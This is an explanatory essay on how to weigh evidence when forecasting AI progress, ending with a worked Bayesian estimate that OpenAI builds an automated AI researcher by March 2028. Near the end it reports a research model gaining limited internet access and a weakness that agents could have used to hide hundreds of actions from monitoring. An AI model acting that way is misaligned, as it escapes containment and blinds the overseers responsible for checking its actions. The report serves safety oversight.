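Newer questions have to follow stricter rules about who decides how they are settled. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* leave every decision to the site's administrators and bar question authors from deciding, while its *Question Approval Checklist* also allows an outside third party to decide. But an administrator could still base a decision on a company's announcement. Metaculus also normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle. That favours questions answered by a single published number, which in AI often comes from a developer.

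The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a lighter approach. It cites company research freely but puts an asterisk on references that AI companies published or that their employees mostly wrote. Readers can see which sources had an interest in the result, but not how much that interest affected it. The report also describes an "evaluation gap": tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will perform in real use, a problem that also affects independent tests.

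### Three anchors at the AI Futures Project

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published an unusually open account of how it weighs evidence. The group wants to know when AI will become an *Automated Coder*, a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its earlier model relied on METR's time horizons. The new one uses three *anchors*: time horizon, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI developer. The group extrapolates each anchor until it reaches the level the group expects of an Automated Coder.

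The three authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, each chose their own parameters and anchor weights. The group gives uplift the most weight, even though it says time horizons are easier to measure.

This is because somebody has to decide where the extrapolation stops. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and the group isn't sure that any finite one would be enough. Its members also disagree with other forecasters about how sharply time horizon growth will speed up, which can change the forecast date a lot. The end point for uplift is clearer. Kokotajlo puts it at 20x, and the figure in the full model is 32x, a difference of less than four months at his assumed rate of growth.

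Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely connected to coding ability. It has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow from Anthropic's tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

Kokotajlo estimated present uplift at 2x after looking at three figures. Anthropic's staff survey gave 4x. METR's second trial gave 1.04x to 1.2x, which he treats as close to a lower bound because METR thinks its own result is too low. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. The table shows when coding uplift would reach 20x from each starting point if the part above 1x doubles every five months from August 2026.

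| Present uplift | Where it comes from | Doublings needed | Reaches 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's trial, low end | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | METR's trial, high end | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt's estimate | 4.8 | August 2028 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic's survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |

An estimate based only on the randomised trial would be at least 20 months behind one based only on the company's figure. Part of this gap arises because METR collected its data months earlier. If the same growth rate applied from December 2025, METR's 1.2x would have grown to about 1.6x by August. But Anthropic's 4x, which the group dates to April, would have grown to about 6x, so the two estimates would still be far apart.

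Kokotajlo largely set aside the self-reports in Anthropic's surveys when estimating the present level, and his estimate ended up closest to the guess of a well-informed outsider. He did start from those surveys when estimating the growth rate, since a constant bias wouldn't distort it much.

He was also struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date, and this made him more confident. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because he chose the parameters for all three anchors and they share one model of how computing power and research will grow. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously picked numbers that fit their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing them, but Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

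Halstead and Lifland also discount their own model. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% to account for factors it leaves out. Lifland sets his dates later than the model's for a similar reason. He did the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. He said 2030, and he now thinks that date looks better.

Forecasting groups use some evidence that readers can't see. For example, Lifland and Halstead took into account an unpublished test by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research is worth doing.

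Another reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra had changed the forecast. The answer was that it probably hadn't, because the forecasting model already assumes a stronger AI will arrive every few months. An expected launch has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however much attention it gets.

The group was less strict about one of its own misses. It had predicted how much public attention AI would get and had chosen a survey to measure it. When the survey showed no increase, the group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to its members. A commenter replied that he trusted the survey more than their impressions. Kokotajlo agreed that people with no other information should trust the survey more.

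### Borrowing from spies and doctors

Intelligence services have long rated sources and their reports separately. In the Admiralty code, which NATO uses, a letter from A to E rates how reliable the source has been, and a number from 1 to 5 rates how believable the report is, from "confirmed by other sources" to "improbable". An F or a 6 means that nobody can judge.

Grading the source by letter and the claim by number is useful for AI because good sources sometimes pass on bad figures. Axios might deserve a B, but its report that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion fits so badly with the company's quarterly revenue that the claim deserves a 4 or a 5. An anonymous account that posts a new theorem with a valid Lean proof would get F1.

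The code has known problems. Analysts tend to give matching ratings, so a report from a B source nearly always gets a 2, which defeats the purpose of having two scales. "Confirmed by other sources" means little if ten news sites have copied one press release. The code also doesn't rate relevance, so a report can get A1 even if it is irrelevant to the question.

Medicine's GRADE system covers relevance. It rates a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low, and reviewers then raise or lower the rating for stated reasons. Five reasons lower it, and each has an equivalent in AI.

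| Reason to lower the rating | Example from AI |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | OpenAI decides whether its own agents succeeded |
| Inconsistency | Two harnesses give 62.7% and 99.9% |
| Indirectness | The test uses puzzle games, but the forecast is about research |
| Imprecision | FrontierMath Tier 4 has only 43 problems |
| Publication bias | A company shows only the benchmarks its model does well on |

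Reviewers can also raise a rating, for example when an effect is very large or when the likely biases would have hidden it. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, a difference far too large to be noise. METR's second trial fits the second case, because the tasks that developers held back probably hid part of the speedup.

### A default order for AI progress

A forecaster can combine these ideas by giving each kind of evidence a starting position and then moving individual items up or down.

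| Evidence, strongest first | What it measures | Usual failure | Moves it up | Moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests on hidden tasks | Ability on unfamiliar problems | The setup draws out too little of the model's ability | Repeated runs, realistic tasks | Faulty tasks, scores near the maximum |
| Outside studies of a company's internal data | Progress before release | The company controls access | The evaluator decides what to publish | Redactions |
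| Independent tests on public tasks | Ability on known problems | The model trained on the answers | Similar scores on new questions | Answers that have been online for years |
| Developers' benchmark scores | Best performance under the company's conditions | Unfair comparisons | Full details of the harness and settings | An unreleased version of the model |
| Filed accounts and counts of chips | Demand and resources | Neither shows ability directly | A tested link to capability | Plans mixed in with spending |
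| Developers' records of their agents' work | Usefulness in real research | The company picks and grades the tasks | A fixed sample and an outside grader | Definitions that change |
| Staff surveys of speedup | What employees believe | Overestimates | The same question asked repeatedly | Few respondents |
| Leaders' timelines and targets | Beliefs and intentions | Optimism | A probability, a date and a definition | A share sale under way |

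This ranking applies to questions about what AI can do. Someone forecasting how much computing power Anthropic will have next year should put Anthropic's accounts at the top. An item can also move several places. OpenAI's report that agents succeed at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks starts near the bottom because OpenAI did the grading, but it should move up a little because OpenAI also published much lower rates for some kinds of work.

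### When the top of the ranking fails

Independent evaluations often understate what a model can do. OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but it was right that customers would normally use the changed settings.

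Sometimes a score is wrong for a trivial reason. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing should get 25%, Epoch AI recorded 15% for an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, because it didn't write its answers in the required format. For open models, Epoch AI found that hosting companies made more mistakes with new releases than with established ones. The first independent scores for a new model, which are the ones people most want to see, are therefore the least reliable.

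Companies can also make outside testing difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its filters blocked many prompts about biology and cybersecurity or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI got 93.2% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.6% when it counted them as failures, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Forecasters can learn very little from the lower score about what Anthropic can build, though it is a fair guide to what a biologist could do with the product. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts for 30 days.

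Evaluators can also run out of suitable tasks. METR already calls time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and as models approach that limit, its results depend more on how it analyses the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less. In an informal poll, METR's staff gave about a 60% chance that the organisation would still be reporting a comparable figure at the end of 2026.

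More tasks would help, but some questions would require a great many. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks in every range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model would complete only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

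Even a flawless set of self-contained tasks like METR's would omit the collaboration that most months-long human projects require. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* also questions whether "time horizon" still means much for work that takes several weeks. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split among several people, but a longer project may be divisible into parts. An AI that can do each part might complete a project far longer than any single task it has mastered.

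FrontierMath shows that evidence can be flawed even when it seemed to belong in the top rank. Epoch AI, an independent institute, ran the benchmark on mostly secret problems, but OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, and Epoch later had to correct errors in 42% of the whole set. Epoch now adjusts the scores of models tested only on the old version. Because 43% of the old problems outside Tier 4 had errors, the highest possible score on them was 57%, so a model that got 40% is treated as having solved 40/57, or 70%, of the sound ones. Before the correction, a forecaster would have thought that model had much further to go.

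A precise measure of the wrong thing can also deserve less weight than a rough measure of the right one. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive and has two sources, with errors measured in doublings:

- METR-style tests give the current time horizon to within half a doubling, but the forecaster's guess at the horizon required could be off by three. Together these give an error of √(0.5² + 3²) = 3.04 doublings, or about 12 months if each doubling takes four months.
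- Staff surveys, after a correction for bias, give the current uplift only to within one doubling, but the forecaster knows the uplift required to within 0.7. The combined error is √(1² + 0.7²) = 1.22 doublings, or about 6 months if each doubling takes five months.

If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one over the square of each error, which gives the surveys 80% and the tests 20%. Measuring the current time horizon perfectly would only lower the surveys' weight to 79%. Halving the surveys' error would have a much larger effect, cutting the uncertainty of the uplift forecast from about 6 months to just over 4.

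## A worked forecast: an automated AI researcher by March 2028

A forecaster who applies these methods might give OpenAI about a 25% chance of meeting its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The inputs are illustrative judgements, and another careful forecaster could choose different ones, but writing them down shows where the two disagree.

### A rule that keeps OpenAI from grading itself

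The forecaster must first decide what would count as success, because descriptions of the target differ. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took it to mean an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. Fortune described a system that could set its own research questions. In September 2026, OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision", which could mean that a person can shut it down or that a person corrects every experiment.

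Under the rule used here, the answer is yes if an OpenAI system passes the following test by 31 March 2028:

- An outside body gives the system ten broad topics in AI research. For each one, the system picks a question, designs and runs the experiments, and writes up the result. Each project has to be large enough to take a skilled researcher at least a month.
- People may watch, and may stop the system for safety reasons, but they may not supply ideas, code or corrections.
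- Graders whom OpenAI neither chose nor pays compare each project with human researchers' work on the same topic, without knowing which is which.
- A separate team reruns the main experiments and gets the same results.
- At least seven of the ten projects pass.

With only ten projects in the test, luck can affect the result. A system that succeeds at half of such projects would pass 17% of the time, and one that succeeds at 80% would pass 88% of the time.

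If nobody runs the test by the deadline, the answer is no. This rule is harsh on OpenAI, which might have such a system and keep it private. But the obvious alternative is to accept the company's announcement, and OpenAI has already declared one milestone met by its own definition.

### The latest outside forecasts

The starting probability should come from evidence other than OpenAI's statements. Outside forecasts are the natural source, and they have changed a lot this year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for an Automated Coder of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published after METR's November study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a more demanding milestone, a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, would probably arrive in 2027. The milestone is reached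 when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030, according to a post of his quoted in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

| Forecast | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
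| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% for 2027, but "not so far under" |

The group revised its forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

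Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated several trends. Extending the recent improvement in AI's *research taste*, its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speedup gives mid-2028. These methods rely on much the same data from one company, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The staff reports are especially doubtful. Anthropic employees put their speedup at about 12x in October, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

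Readers also can't check a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR discloses this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and warns that the benchmark index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

That warning matters for research, where it is often hard to tell whether a result is good. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's test suite, AI's time horizon is around 20 times longer on easily verified software tasks but two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is growing every month. According to Redwood's post, the gap between METR's suite and internal tasks is not growing rapidly, so the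 two disagree about the gap's trend as well as its size.

### Setting the starting probability

None of these forecasts answers the question directly. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to beat the best human team, while OpenAI's system would only have to match human work on seven projects out of ten, which could happen sooner. But Lifland and colleagues count a success at any company, assume that nobody deliberately slows down, and don't require an outside test.

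A forecaster can allow for most of these differences with three judgements:

- There is a 45% chance that some company will have a system good enough to pass by March 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down. This is well below what Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies, because of Naam's evidence and the redactions.
- If some company has one, there is a 70% chance that OpenAI does. METR's evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, and OpenAI may be behind.
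- If OpenAI has one, there is an 80% chance that it allows the test and that the graders finish in time.

Multiplying these gives 0.45 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.25. The possibility of a slowdown comes in later, as part of the contrary evidence, so that it counts only once. (The separation from OpenAI's statements isn't perfect, since the outside forecasters had read them too.)

### Adding OpenAI's two claims

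The starting odds are 1 to 3, or 0.333. The announced target is only weak evidence, so the forecaster might put the probability of the announcement at 0.65 if OpenAI will succeed and 0.5 if it won't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.3.

OpenAI's claim to have met its self-graded research intern goal gets a likelihood ratio of 1.5, because the estimated probability that OpenAI would make this claim is 0.9 if it is on course to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and 0.6 if it isn't.

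The two claims aren't independent, because the same optimism, or the same wish to impress investors, could have produced both. The forecaster therefore uses a combined factor of 1.7 instead of 1.95, the product of 1.3 and 1.5. Once the target has counted for 1.3, the intern claim contributes a factor of only 1.7/1.3, or about 1.31.

### The contrary evidence

The main contrary evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own agents, which still need a lot of human help with longer tasks. Their unaided success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, so the odds of success grew 3.6-fold in seven months, from 0.15 to 0.54. If the odds keep growing at that rate, agents will reach 90% success around the end of January 2028. They would then be reliable at a day's work only two months before the deadline for reliably doing a month's work. The agents may be improving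 more slowly than this if researchers also changed what they delegated.

According to OpenAI's November update, the median researcher in the company's survey said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but a team with a Superhuman AI Researcher should be willing to trade all of its headcount.

OpenAI also hasn't shown a doubling in its pace of progress. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured across the industry from late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so the comparison could hide a real acceleration, but the difference it shows is far smaller than METR's 1.9x figure for Anthropic.

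Since this autumn, a forecaster can no longer add that Anthropic hasn't doubled its pace either. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.

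Finally, OpenAI has paused training twice. The first pause lasted two weeks and ended in August. The second began after a research model got limited internet access in September, and it ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI describes containing its frontier models in offline environments.

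Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, too short to threaten a deadline in 2028, but a longer one may follow. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

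The target date seems unchanged. The Indian Express still gave it as March 2028 in early November. On 18 November OpenAI wrote that its progress reports "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI). That statement is compatible with a more modest system in 2028, but OpenAI did not withdraw the target in it.

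A forecaster might assign ratios of 0.8 to the agents' record, 0.85 to the lack of a visible doubling and 0.9 to the risk of further pauses. Their product is about 0.6.

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.333 | 25% |
| OpenAI announces the target | 1.3 | 0.433 | 30% |
| OpenAI says it met the intern goal | 1.31 | 0.567 | 36% |
| Contrary evidence | 0.6 | 0.340 | 25% |

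Someone who starts from the same 25% but takes both of OpenAI's statements at face value might give each a likelihood ratio of 5 and leave out the contrary evidence. The odds would then be 0.333 × 5 × 5 = 8.3, a probability of 89%. A ratio of 5 is hard to defend for a goal that Altman said the company might totally fail to reach.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

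| Input | Value used | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Announced target | 1.3 | 1 | 21% | 1.5 | 28% |
| Intern claim, after the target | 1.31 | 1 | 21% | 2.5 | 39% |
| Contrary evidence | 0.6 | 0.3 | 15% | 1 | 36% |

The starting probability affects the forecast most. OpenAI's claims and the contrary evidence almost cancel out (1.7 × 0.6 = 1.02), so the forecast ends up nearly where it began. The starting probability also has the widest plausible range. Raising it from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine, while moving across the plausible range for the contrary evidence multiplies them by a little over three.

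Most of that range comes from the 45% estimate that some company will have a good enough system. A forecaster who trusts Lifland and colleagues and raises it to 70% gets a final probability of 40%, while one who sides with Naam and lowers it to 20% gets 11%. Time spent studying whether benchmarks reflect real research is therefore likely to improve the forecast more than time spent interpreting OpenAI's announcements.

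The starting point is also unstable, as the three months between the group's August and November forecasts show. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. A forecaster using the best outside views at the time would have started well below 25%.

### What would change the forecast

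The forecast would change most if an outside team replicated a month-long research project that an OpenAI system had carried out without human help. That would raise it from 25% to 67%, assuming such a replication is six times as likely if OpenAI will pass the test as if it won't. If an outside study of OpenAI as deep as METR's study of Anthropic found that AI had doubled the company's pace of progress, the forecast would rise from 25% to 46%, assuming a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

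OpenAI's own figures can provide an earlier check. On the current trend, agents working alone should succeed at about 57% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by March 2027. A rate still below 45% at that point would be a reason to halve the odds, lowering the forecast to 15%. The check works only if OpenAI keeps choosing and grading tasks the same way.

The forecast should also rise if OpenAI's researchers begin to credit agents with most of the central ideas behind a new model, though by less than it would for a replicated project. One researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra credited Codex with key insights, according to Infobae, and another said his own idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Others complained that agents still lack research taste.

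A pause of six months or more, or an industry agreement to slow development, would sharply lower the probability. OpenAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, so its leaders might choose to miss their own date.

If OpenAI announced that it had built the automated researcher, the forecast should rise less than most people would expect. Suppose the company would announce success by the deadline with probability 0.95 if its system could pass the outside test, and 0.5 if it couldn't. Until someone ran the test, the announcement would raise the forecast only from 25% to 39%. Under the same assumptions, the chance that OpenAI will make the announcement is about 61%, more than twice the chance that its system will pass.
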